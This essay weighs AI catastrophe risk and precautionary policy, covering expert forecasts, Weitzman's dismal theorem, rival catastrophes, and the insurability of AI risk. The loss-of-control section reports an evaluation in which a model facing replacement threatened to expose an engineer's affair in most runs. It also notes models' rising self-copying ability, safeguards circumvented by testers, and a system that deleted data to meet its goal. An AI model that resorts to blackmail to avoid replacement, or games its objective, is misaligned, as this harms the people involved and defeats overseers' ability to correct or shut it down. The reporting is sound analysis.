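| Experts, 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | An AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | By 2050 | Median 62% |
| The same experts | AI causes the deaths of over 10% of humanity within five years | By 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
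| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | No date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction through AI | By 2100 | Median 3%, middle half from 0.25% to 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction through AI | By 2100 | Median 0.38%, top quarter from 1% |

Much of the variation comes from different definitions of "catastrophe". Saeri and colleagues count a financial loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe, which is less than five times what Americans reported losing to cybercrime in 2025. They first set the threshold at $10 billion but raised it because some AI-related risks already cost more than that every year. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity, and its median expert put the chance of that by 2030 at 0.08% with slow AI progress and 1% with rapid progress. The experts behind the 21.5% and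 0.08% estimates for a catastrophe by 2030 were therefore mostly answering different questions rather than contradicting each other.

The estimates also depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a Harvard audience who answered nearly the same question as the 2023 researchers and gave an average of 50.5% before the event. People who attend an event on AI and extinction are presumably more worried than most. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge a milder version of this problem in their own study, since experts who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be unusually concerned about it. Their 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4% around the panel's average of 21.5% shows only how much that average might change with a different sample of similar experts, who could all be wrong in the same direction.

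The wording of the survey question about extinction matters less than critics sometimes suggest. AI Impacts, which ran the 2023 survey, reports in its *FAQ* that three versions of the question produced a median of 5% and a fourth produced 10%. Wording mattered far more for questions about the timing of AI progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites the researchers' 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2047. When asked instead when machines could fully automate every occupation, the researchers gave a 50% chance by 2116. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the next edition of the survey, from 2024, under the heading "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

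Researchers can agree on policy without agreeing on how probable a hazard is. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems.

### What happens when forecasters argue

If the disagreement arose because people had read different things, discussion should reduce it. The organisers of the 2022 tournament tested this over several months and paid participants for persuading each other. They reported that "few minds were changed", even among the most active participants.

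In a 2023 follow-up, the organisers brought together eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics to find out why they disagreed. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Almost exactly the same range left the £200 billion safety rule undecided. Many of the disagreements stemmed from general views of how the world works, which the participants had held before they thought about AI.

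Saeri and colleagues showed experts each other's anonymous ratings and reasons after each round and let them revise their own. By the end, the experts largely agreed on who was most vulnerable and who should be responsible, but they remained sharply divided over the probability of catastrophe. The division was wider for misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend, than for harms that have already occurred, such as cybercrime.

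In 2022, superforecasters and experts differed by a factor of eight on the probability of extinction, and disagreement about how fast AI will improve doesn't seem to explain the gap. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median superforecaster expected AI to succeed at 80% of eight-hour software tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert. The two groups also gave similar probabilities for accidents of a size that people have seen before. Superforecasters put the chance of an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 at 70%, slightly above the experts' 62%.

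### Narayanan and Kapoor against Tokson

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on any of these extinction estimates. Extinction through AI has no reference class, and they think the suggested substitutes, such as animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution, provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. There is also no tested model. When they read the reasons that forecasters gave in the 2022 tournament, they found casual speculation. They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and some scoring rules impose an unlimited penalty for giving 0% to something that then happens, so it is safer to guess high.

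In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, a reply published by Lawfare, the law professor Tokson (2024) accepts that the whole scenario is new but argues that each of its parts has precedents. The parts are the development of AI more capable than people, the failure to align it with human goals, and the extinction of the species it displaces. AI already beats people at chess and Go. One system trained to sort data quickly learned to delete it all because that was quickest. Since humans came to dominate the planet, other species have died out at 100 to 1,000 times the earlier rate. Tokson says forecasters can estimate the probability of each part and multiply the estimates.

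The multiplication is valid if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. But uncertainty multiplies too. Suppose the precedents narrow each of the three probabilities to between 10% and 60%, which would be a considerable achievement. The result is then

Lowest: 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%

Highest: 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 22%

Splitting up the scenario may therefore lead back to the same range that the sceptics and the worried already disagree over. The precedents also provide the least evidence on the most important question, which is how often people would fail to correct a system more capable than themselves. The data-deleting program shows that AI can misunderstand its instructions, but its makers could switch it off and fix it.

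Tokson does show that the estimates aren't arbitrary, since evidence can raise or lower them. New evidence keeps arriving, particularly on capabilities, which bear on the first of his three steps. Forecasters also have a short track record on capabilities. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, predictions of AI progress during 2025 were about right on benchmark scores and too low on revenue.

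Tokson is less careful with the surveys. He writes that a majority of AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. In the 2023 survey, the share was between 38% and 51%, depending on the question, so he could claim at most "about half."

The two sides disagree at least as much about who bears the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so those who want restrictions must justify their probability estimates. They set aside why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because nobody is using low estimates to justify restrictions. Tokson answers that this principle would invalidate a huge share of existing law. The Wingspread Statement puts the burden on developers. A regulator who followed it would restrict AI because of the same lack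 of evidence that leads Narayanan and Kapoor to argue against restricting it.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible. In the earlier example, these are measures that would still be worth their cost if the probability were 0.1%. This excludes the £200 billion rule, although their argument does not show that the probability is below 4%. They add that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and promise to argue for this in a later essay. A commenter objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it.

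### Cybercrime and other narrower harms

Forecasters have much better evidence about harms that happen every year. Victims reported $10.3 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2022 and nearly $21 billion in 2025. Starting from those figures, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expects reported losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. In the rapid case, the experts see a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more.

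Faster AI progress therefore raises the experts' forecast for cybercrime by about half, whereas it raises their probability of a global catastrophe by 2100 fivefold. The cybercrime forecasts are still judgements, not the output of a tested model. But the FBI publishes a new total every year, so anyone can check which forecasts were accurate, and a regulator can use them in an ordinary benefit-cost analysis with a wide margin of error. Premise 2 is false of harms like this one, and a government doesn't need a special rule for unknown probabilities to act against AI-enabled fraud.

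These forecasts are much less useful for estimating the likelihood of the catastrophes that the six-premise argument is about. Fraud losses are the sum of many separate crimes, so one year's total is a fair guide to the next. An attack that shut down a country's power grid for a month would be a single event, and a forecaster could predict the FBI's total accurately for a decade without learning how likely such an attack was.

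## Damage that cannot be bounded or measured

The earlier calculation for a £200 billion safety rule worked only because it assumed a loss of £10 trillion. Premise 3 says that the damage from an AI catastrophe is credible, irreversible and without known bound. If that is right, no analyst can defend such a figure. Supporters of the premise have to show that the damage is too large or too strange to measure and that the scenario is still plausible enough to take seriously, and these two requirements are in tension.

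### Limits, prices, gaps and permanence

An insurer who covers a house can't lose more than the house is worth. Most risks have a similar cap because they threaten only one part of what a person or society has. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Weitzman (2009) argues that climate change has no known cap because the most extreme scenarios would damage almost everything people value at once.

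Other losses have an obvious limit but no agreed price. Extinction would kill about eight billion people, but a government can't work out from that number how much to spend on avoiding it. Nor can it use what people pay to reduce their own risks, because nobody buys or sells small risks to civilisation. Phillips-Robins cites the judge Richard Posner's "minimum estimate" of $600 trillion for the cost of extinction and adds that many other estimates are far higher. A lasting loss of self-government is even harder to price. If AI systems took over every government and made everyone twice as rich, an economist who measured only consumption would record an improvement.

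The choice of price can decide a case by itself. Conn (2017), in *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?*, quotes the philosopher Patrick Lin on a catastrophe that would affect everyone in the world and has a probability of 0.000001%. Lin warns that numbers this large "break the formula every time". If the sum includes only people alive today, they don't:

0.00000001 × 8 billion = 80 expected deaths,

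which is a normal size of problem for a safety regulator. Somebody who also counts ten thousand trillion people who might otherwise live in the future gets an expected loss of 100 million lives from the same probability.

Some of the damage may be missing from the list of known risks, as ozone depletion was before 1974. Nobody can estimate the damage from an outcome that nobody has thought of, but there can be signs that the list is incomplete. *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2011) cites Antarctic ice records showing that carbon dioxide stayed between roughly 180 and 280 parts per million for 800,000 years. By 2011 it was above 390, and it had risen more in ten years than in any earlier thousand. A climate this far outside its record may well change in unexpected ways, and no record exists for machines more capable than people.

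Damage can be permanent without being large. The extinction of a beetle species is a small loss, but nobody can reverse it, whereas people rebuilt most of the European cities damaged in the Second World War within a few decades. When damage is permanent, people can't undo a mistake by stopping once they notice it. For example, a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, can't recall the copies that others have downloaded.

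### Fat tails

The tail of a probability distribution is its extreme end. In a thin tail, probabilities fall exponentially or faster as outcomes become more extreme, while in a fat tail they fall more slowly, for example as an inverse power of the outcome's size. Human height has a thin tail, with a few people over seven feet tall and nobody over nine. Changes in share prices have a fat tail. Phillips-Robins notes that the largest monthly rise in the S&P 500 between 1871 and 2021 was 50.3%, whereas the expected record under a normal distribution with the same average and spread would be about 16%.

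Ordinary data may not show which kind of tail a danger has. Weitzman fitted two probability curves to the same two estimates of the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, a 50% chance of at least 3°C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C.

| Warming of at least | Fat tail (Pareto distribution) | Thin tail (normal distribution) |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5°C | 15% | 15% |
| 6°C | 6% | 2% |
| 10°C | 1.4% | 0.00007% |
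| 12°C | 0.8% | 0.00000003% |

The curves agree at 4.5°C and differ by a factor of 20,000 at 10°C, where nobody has any observations to choose between them.

How much this matters depends on how quickly the losses grow. Suppose that disasters come in sizes of £1 billion, £10 billion, £100 billion and so on, and that the smallest has a 10% chance of happening. If each size is a hundred times rarer than the one before, the expected loss is

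£100m + £10m + £1m + … ≈ £111m.

If each size is only five times rarer, it is

£100m + £200m + £400m + …, which has no limit.

An analyst can stop the quickly shrinking series after a few terms and be nearly right. In the growing series, moving the cutoff from disasters of £1 trillion to disasters of £1,000 trillion raises the expected loss from £1.5 billion to £12.7 billion, even though the analyst has learned nothing new about the disasters in between. Both tails are fat in the technical sense, so a fat tail alone doesn't make the expected loss infinite.

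### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Weitzman's 2009 dismal theorem shows that the expected loss can be unbounded even if the danger itself has a thin tail.

He starts from the ordinary assumption that an extra pound is worth more to the poor than to the rich. In a common version, the value of an extra pound is proportional to 1/c², where c is consumption and the exponent, 2, measures how averse people are to risk. If consumption fell to a tenth of today's level, an extra pound would be worth 100 times as much as now, and at a hundredth, 10,000 times as much. Its value grows without limit as consumption approaches zero.

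Next, suppose that future growth follows a normal distribution but nobody knows how spread out it is. People have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations, which can never completely rule out very large spreads. Averaging over all the possible spreads produces a Student's t distribution, which has a fat tail. The tail gets thinner with more data but remains fat for any finite number of observations.

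Now let x be the size of a collapse, so that consumption falls to e⁻ˣ of its present level. A 90% fall is x = 2.3 and a 99% fall is x = 4.6. Far out in the tail the probability shrinks like 1/xᵐ, where m is larger the more people know. The value of an extra pound grows like e²ˣ. Multiplying them gives

e²ˣ / xᵐ,

and this eventually grows without limit for any m, because an exponential always overtakes a power. The expected value of an extra pound in the future is therefore infinite. Taken literally, this means that people today should give up almost everything to make the future slightly safer.

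Weitzman doesn't take the infinity literally. He sets a minimum level of consumption, at which everyone is dead, and derives it from how much people would pay to avoid that outcome. Using a rough figure for individuals, which values a life at about 100 times a year's consumption, the minimum is 1% of today's level. He thinks the figure for civilisation should be much higher, and at 1,000 times a year's consumption the minimum falls to 0.1%. The result is no longer infinite, but it depends on the value placed on civilisation, which nobody knows. He accepts that the theorem implies a need for more caution but says he doesn't know how much more.

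The floor helps more when people know more. The expression e²ˣ / xᵐ shrinks until x reaches m/2, then grows. If people know a lot, say m = 20, the growth begins when consumption is 1/22,000 of today's. That is far below what people need to survive, so they can ignore the growth. If they know less, say m = 4, it begins at about 14% of today's consumption, where people would be poor but could survive.

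This fits Weitzman's ranking of dangers. He worried less about asteroids than about climate change because astronomers know a good deal about orbits and past collisions. He also worried less about genetically modified crops, which Taleb and colleagues made their main example of possible ruin, because nature has already tried countless mutations and wild plants have survived the competition. Advanced AI has no comparable record of past events or natural trials. Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen possible nightmares and felt that climate change was more critical than any of them, but he called this little more than intuition and offered no argument about computers.

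### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus built DICE, probably the best-known economic model of climate change. Extended to 10°C of warming, its damage formula gives a loss of 19% of world output. With that loss, after two centuries of 2% growth, people would be 44 times as rich as now instead of 55 times. Weitzman finds this hard to believe, although he grants that Nordhaus never meant the formula to be used for such high temperatures.

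Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, agrees that the choice of distribution matters but finds that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, explains these conditions with an earthquake example. Planners who consider only earthquakes likely to happen once a century might ban building within 100 metres of a fault. If they repeat the analysis with rarer and rarer earthquakes, the distance usually soon stops changing much. Under the dismal theorem, it would keep growing, to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, so there would be no best distance.

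For that to happen, near-zero consumption has to be infinitely bad. Nordhaus thinks this is unrealistic, because a society that held this view would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid, however small the chance of a collision. The tail also has to be very fat compared with people's aversion to risk. To see how fat real tails are, he looked at the worst ten-year falls in output across 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Output fell by more than half in 1.1% of cases. Using a typical value for the tail, he calculates that the theorem holds only if risk aversion is at least 4, twice what Weitzman assumes. He also uses the ice record to argue that a doubling of carbon dioxide can't cause more than about 12°C of warming, which would cut off the temperature tail.

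These are good replies about climate change, but they don't apply well to AI. The most extreme data in Nordhaus's tail all come from Liberia, and when one country collapses, others can trade with it and send aid. Falls in national output are therefore weak evidence about a disaster that strikes every country at once. AI researchers also have nothing like an ice core to help them work out an upper limit.

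Nordhaus also observes that the theorem contains no policies. If nothing could stop the worst asteroids, they would make no difference to what a government should do. Likewise, an enormous possible loss from AI supports a restriction only if the restriction makes that loss less likely.

Supporters of premise 3 need only show that the answer changes greatly with the value assigned to extinction and with where the analyst cuts off the tail, not that the expected loss is infinite. Nordhaus's replies do not remove this sensitivity for AI.

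### Manson's rival catastrophes

Weitzman and Nordhaus were arguing about a danger with a known physical basis. A principle that required a response to every imaginable catastrophe would be much harder to defend. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, build on the philosopher Neil Manson's objection to what he calls the catastrophe principle, which requires precautions against an activity if, for all anyone knows, it could cause a catastrophe.

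Manson compares precaution against unbounded damage to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that it is prudent to believe in God, because unbelief might lead to eternal punishment. Critics answer that there might instead be a god who rewards people for following the evidence and punishes those who believe out of caution. Nobody can rule out either god, so the wager gives no reason to prefer belief to unbelief.

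The same reply works against an imagined AI catastrophe. If somebody wants to ban advanced AI because it might exterminate humanity, an opponent can imagine an asteroid that only advanced AI could deflect. The ban might then also lead to extinction, so the catastrophe principle forbids both developing AI and banning it. The ban's supporter can't object that the asteroid is much less likely, because the principle ignores likelihood.

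Phillips-Robins mentions a partial remedy for people who do use probabilities. They can start from a general expectation of how much good or harm a type of action usually does, and give less weight to a particular estimate the more uncertain it is. On some models, the resulting probability falls faster than the claimed stakes rise. For example, a claim that a policy will save ten lives may be believable, but a claim that it will save billions suggests a mistake. This guards against wild stories, but it would also have counted against early warnings of real catastrophes.

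### What makes a threat credible

Supporters of precaution usually reply to Manson that only credible threats count. Gardiner, whose conditions for using maximin are the model for the six premises, requires the outcomes to be "in some adequate sense 'realistic'", as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it. Deciding which outcomes meet that standard takes a lot of judgement.

Resnik's rule, which calls for reasonable measures against plausible and serious threats, is more specific. In *The precautionary principle and medical decision making* (2004), he applies it to doctors and patients who lack evidence about the outcomes of their choices. A threat is plausible if there are scientific arguments for it. For example, it might fit with what scientists know, explain something they have observed, or resemble a past case. Resnik does not require a probability, and he allows that a threat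 can be plausible even when people think it almost impossible.

Resnik's test can be looser than Gardiner's because less follows from passing it. A threat that passes Resnik's test requires only a reasonable response, which could be as little as further research. If an outcome passes Gardiner's test and his other conditions hold, the worst case determines the decision. The six-premise argument also bases the decision on the worst case, so it needs a stricter test than Resnik's.

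A physics scare shows how such a test can work without a number. Some scientists suggested that a particle accelerator might create a "strangelet", a clump of quarks that could collapse the Earth into a very dense sphere. They had a mechanism, so the threat was worth examining. However, cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions on the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. Manson's asteroid isn't worth examining in this way, because nobody has seen it and there is no reason to think that only AI could deflect it.

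Turner and Hartzell point out that it is hard to decide how much evidence to require. If the standard is too low, every activity counts as a threat. If it is too high, the principle no longer applies to the uncertain cases people wanted it for. The strangelet case counts against Phillips-Robins's view that any such standard is implicitly a probability, since people can reject a scenario because one of its steps conflicts with observation, without first estimating the scenario's probability. They will still have difficulty comparing two scenarios when neither has been rejected.

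A credibility test also excludes real but surprising dangers along with imaginary ones, a drawback its supporters seldom mention. In 1960, a warning that CFCs could damage the ozone layer would have failed the test.

Three AI scenarios have enough of a mechanism for someone to check them step by step.

### Help with a pandemic weapon

In this scenario, a person with little training in biology who wants to cause mass death gets an AI system to explain how to obtain, produce and release a dangerous pathogen. The pathogen then spreads by itself, so the damage does not depend on the attacker's resources. Deaths from past pandemics follow a fat-tailed distribution, in which the few deadliest pandemics account for most of the deaths.

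AI developers have already treated uncertainty about this possibility as a reason for precaution. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards because its tests could not rule out that the model would give significant help to people with basic scientific training. The model's system card, which reports the results of those tests, describes a trial in which participants planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Those using the model scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. OpenAI took a similar step that July with ChatGPT agent, although it said it had no definitive evidence that a novice could use the system to cause severe biological harm. In December 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute reported that it had found ways around the safeguards in every system it tested, but that the time needed to do so for biological misuse had risen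 from ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart.

The doubtful step is turning a written plan into a working weapon. Growing and handling a pathogen takes materials, equipment and practical skill, so someone who writes a high-scoring plan may not be able to carry it out. Still, every step has some precedent, since people have made biological weapons and pathogens cause pandemics. The scenario easily passes Resnik's test and has a good claim to be realistic in Gardiner's sense. Its harm is also the easiest of the three to measure. A pandemic that killed 50 million people would be horrifying, but economists could value those deaths in the usual way, and the survivors could recover.

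### Loss of control over a capable system

A capable enough misaligned system could work out that it would fail if people corrected it or shut it down, and try to prevent them from doing so. If it could copy itself to other computers and get money and computing power, people might be unable to stop it.

Evidence supports several parts of this. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a test in which the model read invented company emails revealing that a new system would replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs even when the emails described the replacement as sharing its values. The testers had designed the situation to leave it few other options, so the figure doesn't show how often a model would do this in normal use. The AI Security Institute found that success in tests of the skills a system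 would need to copy itself rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The Hugging Face break-in is more worrying in one respect, because the victim was a real company.

None of these incidents came close to a permanent loss of control. For a catastrophe to follow, a system would have to keep defeating everyone who tried to stop it, including people using other AI systems. The case that this could happen rests mostly on argument, so critics can fairly call it speculative. Unlike with Manson's asteroid, though, researchers can observe the earlier steps and track whether they become more common. If the catastrophe did happen, the loss would have no agreed price and people could not reverse it.

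### Gradual loss of human influence

People could lose influence even if AI systems never disobeyed anyone. Governments and companies look after people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that if AI systems came to fill these roles better and more cheaply, institutions would have less reason to respond to human wishes. Organisations that handed more decisions to AI would gain an advantage over those that held back, so the handover might continue even if few people liked where it was leading. Kasirzadeh's accumulative catastrophe ends in collapse, but this process could end in a rich and orderly society that people no longer direct.

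The support for this comes largely from analogy, which Resnik accepts as one ground for plausibility. Governments that rely on oil revenue need less from their citizens and are often less accountable to them. There is little direct evidence. In a British survey that the AI Security Institute reported in 2025, about a third of people had used AI for emotional support or companionship in the past year, but relying on a product is very different from losing political power. System cards also provide little evidence, because developers test one model at a time and this harm would come from the combined effect of many models and many sensible decisions.

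It is also unclear why people couldn't take their influence back. They have votes, courts and legislatures, and past generations used these to regulate factories and railways after becoming dependent on them. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that AI could weaken those same institutions first. That is possible, but nobody has shown that the process would become irreversible, or at what point. The scenario is plausible in Resnik's sense, but it has a weaker claim than the other two to being realistic in Gardiner's sense. It also fits the rest of premise 3 awkwardly, because a lasting loss of self-government is the hardest of these harms to price, but there is less evidence that this harm would last than there is for the others.

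## Insurability as a test of acceptable risk

An insurer needs some idea of what a loss would cost and how large it could get before it can sell cover, and nobody has either for the worst AI catastrophes. Premise 4 is that no one can insure against such a catastrophe or compensate its victims. Some people treat insurability as a test in its own right, arguing that the public shouldn't have to bear this risk if companies whose business is taking on other people's risks won't cover it at any price. Whether that is a good test depends on why insurers turn risks down.

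### Pooling 10,000 policies

Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 one-year policies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss. It should expect 100 claims, which would cost $100 million. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation is about 10 claims, or $10 million. To cover claims up to three standard deviations above the mean, the insurer needs

$100 million + (3 × $10 million) = $130 million.

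If a single cause triggers every loss at once, the expected cost is still $100 million. But in 99 years out of 100 the insurer pays nothing, and in the remaining year it needs

10,000 × $1 million = $10 billion.

Customers have to pay for that reserve. Suppose each premium covers the expected loss of $10,000, and investors put up the rest of the money for a 5% annual return. If the losses are independent, investors put up $30 million and earn $1.5 million a year, which adds $150 to each policy. If the losses share a single cause, investors put up $9.9 billion and earn $495 million a year, which adds $49,500. Few customers would pay $59,500 a year to insure against a 1% chance of losing $1 million.

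Insurers cover some losses with shared causes. One hurricane can damage houses across Miami, so a Florida insurer buys cover from a reinsurer, a company that insures insurers, and the reinsurer spreads its risk across Florida hurricanes and Japanese earthquakes. This works as long as the disaster does not affect most of the world and the claims are small compared with the reinsurers' capital.

### Berliner's nine criteria

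In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, listed nine criteria for deciding whether private insurers can cover a risk. In a report first published in October 2025, the insurance industry's think tank, the Geneva Association (2026), applied these criteria to businesses that use generative AI.

| Criterion | What an insurer wants | Geneva Association on generative AI |
|---|---|---|
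| Randomness | Losses happen by chance | Hard to judge where nobody tests the systems methodically |
| Maximum possible loss | The insurer can survive the worst event | Fails: bad code could disrupt services on a huge scale |
| Average loss | Moderate | Fails: fines and damage to reputation can be very costly |
| Loss frequency | Losses are common enough to estimate | Little data so far, but probably enough in the medium term |
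| Information asymmetry | Customers know little that the insurer doesn't | Fails: insurers struggle to check how customers manage the risk |
| Premiums | Enough to cover losses, but affordable | Uncertainty pushes prices up, which hurts small firms most |
| Coverage limits | High enough to be worth buying | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
| Public policy | Cover fits with society's values | Some AI content is harmful or biased |
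| Law | Cover is legal and the rules are clear | Copyright, liability and AI law are still changing |

Information asymmetry causes two problems. Customers may take less care once they are insured (moral hazard), and those with the most dangerous systems are the most eager to buy insurance (adverse selection).

*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, relies on this assessment but gives two different counts. In its summary, generative AI fails three criteria and is under strain on five more. In its list of key judgements, AI fails on information asymmetry, loss frequency and maximum possible loss, and all six remaining criteria are in doubt. In *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, the Geneva Association's own research summary, Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) single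 out average loss rather than loss frequency, along with maximum possible loss and information asymmetry. The CSIS chapter on the Geneva assessment lists the same three, with five more criteria under strain and one that AI passes, so the list of key judgements looks like a mistake.

The Geneva Association's assessment covers only risks to commercial businesses, and a company can be unable to get cover for a chatbot's mistakes for reasons unrelated to existential risk. The exact count matters less, since the Association calls its grading subjective and invites insurers to dispute it.

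### Beck, Ewald and their critics

The idea that a technology is acceptable only if it can be insured goes back to two books from 1986. In *L'État providence*, the French philosopher François Ewald described how insurance had helped industrial societies live with accidents. Injured workers in France had to prove that their employer was at fault until a law of 1898 gave them compensation without such proof, on the reasoning that any industry produces a fairly steady number of accidents and can pay for them as a cost of doing business. Insurers could cover this compensation because they could calculate the risk, spread it over a population and express it in money.

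The German sociologist Ulrich Beck argued in *Risk Society* that nuclear, chemical and genetic technologies had broken this arrangement because their accidents had no clear limits in space or time, victims often couldn't prove who had caused the harm, and no sum of money could make up for it. In later work, Beck used the behavior of private insurers as evidence against engineers who said that the chance of a nuclear disaster was close to zero. Insurers stood to profit if the engineers were right, yet they refused to cover the full loss. Ewald later connected irreparable damage to precaution. He argued that a promise to compensate for such damage is worth nothing, so a society has to concentrate on prevention.

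Beck had good reason to listen to insurers, because they lose money when they misjudge a risk. By 1918, American and Canadian insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers, and their refusal was a better guide to the danger than most of what governments said about it for decades afterwards.

The sociologists Richard Ericson and Aaron Doyle, who studied the insurance industry after the attacks of September 2001, objected that insurers often do cover risks they can't calculate. They rely on judgement, charge a lot, write short contracts and exclude what worries them most. Where insurers won't offer more cover, governments often step in. Britain set up Pool Re in 1993, after IRA bombs in London led reinsurers to stop covering terrorism, and the United States passed its Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002.

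*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews the record of four such risks. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI cover, so he has an interest in the answer. He finds that insurers price a danger fairly well once they have recognised it, even with few past losses to go on, and badly when they haven't. Life insurers had modelled pandemics and came through COVID-19 without much trouble. Business-interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns and took heavy losses. Some of them thought their contracts excluded pandemics until courts ruled otherwise.

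"Uninsurable" often means only that no insurer will sell cover this year, under present law, at a price customers would pay. This makes Beck's test much weaker, because a risk that is uninsurable now may become insurable when the law or the market changes.

### The Price-Anderson Act

Nuclear power was Beck's main example, and American law on nuclear accidents offers evidence for both sides. Congress allowed private companies to own reactors in 1954, but utilities wouldn't build them without insurance, and insurers wouldn't sell enough of it. Insurers then pooled their money to offer $60 million of cover, and the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 promised up to $500 million more from the government and limited total liability for one accident to the sum of the two.

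Congress later replaced most of the government's share with contributions from the industry. If an accident costs more than the plant's own policy covers, the operators of all the other reactors have to help pay. In 2024 a plant's own policy was worth $500 million, and operators could owe about $158 million for each of some 95 reactors:

$0.5 billion + (95 × $0.158 billion) ≈ $15.5 billion.

The act now runs until 2065. According to Trout, the insurers' pool, American Nuclear Insurers, employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants and bases its premiums partly on what it finds. Its members now profit from covering a risk that private insurers once refused. They have been passing less of it on to reinsurers, which suggests that they have become more confident, even though there have been few accidents to learn from.

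Private insurers agreed to cover only the first part of the loss from an American nuclear accident. Japan's government estimated in 2016 that the Fukushima accident would cost ¥21.5 trillion, or roughly $190 billion, about twelve times what the American system could pay. Beyond that limit, the Price-Anderson Act commits Congress only to consider what else to do. Homeowners can't fill the gap themselves because standard American home policies exclude nuclear accidents.

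The act made nuclear power insurable mainly by limiting how much the industry would have to pay for a disaster. A government could do the same for almost any technology. This is a serious problem with using insurability as a test of safety, because lawmakers can make a technology insurable without making it safer.

### The AI market in 2026

Most business insurance policies don't mention generative AI, because insurers wrote them before companies used it much. Insurers may therefore owe money for AI losses that they never priced, which the industry calls silent cover. More than 60 American property and casualty insurers have now filed to exclude AI losses, most of them using standard wording that became available in January 2026. CSIS cites reporting that state regulators approved over 80% of requests by subsidiaries of large insurers. One insurer, W. R. Berkley, drafted an exclusion for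 any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, under which a customer could lose cover because of an accusation. AIG obtained permission to exclude AI but says it has no current plans to do so.

Specialist insurers sell AI cover, but they limit it to only $25 million to $50 million per customer. The largest developers can get more, though much less than they might need. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks. Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which it is paying from its own funds. Both companies have reportedly considered setting up a captive, an insurance company owned by the developer itself, but the developer would still bear the risk.

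The chart that CSIS presents as a picture of insurers' retreat is weaker evidence than it looks. It sets 14 AI-related losses against eight types of business policy, and 90 of its 112 boxes are marked "excluded". But the Geneva Association adapted it from a 2023 analysis by the insurance broker Aon, which came before most of the new exclusions. Many of the gaps also have little to do with AI. For example, insurance against employment claims doesn't normally pay for patent infringement.

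*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checked 55 threats, from invented facts to deepfake fraud, against 26 insurance products and exclusions. It found a public position on 461 of the 1,430 combinations. Insurers advertised cover in 53% of these 461 cases and excluded the threat in 20%, and their position was unclear in the other 27%. The figure for cover is an upper limit, because the paper relies mostly on marketing material and a contract can cover much less than the advertisement suggests.

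They then tested typical threats against six criteria they had condensed from Berliner's. The risk of a model inventing facts met all six. A mistake by one customer's chatbot does limited damage and is usually unrelated to the next customer's mistake. The only really new problem, they say, is that so many businesses depend on the same few foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build their products. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) put the share of deployments that rely on three providers at over 80%.

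A fault in one of those models could affect thousands of policyholders on the same day. Kevin Kalinich of Aon has said that insurers could not afford an AI provider's mistake that led to 1,000 or 10,000 losses. Spreading the risk across countries or industries doesn't help much if companies everywhere use the same model. Insurers can roughly estimate hurricane damage from wind speeds, but they have no such scale for a faulty model. Leung and colleagues found no insurance product that covers the combined losses. Trout and colleagues want insurers to sell far more AI cover, but still advise them to exclude losses from failures at the model providers for now.

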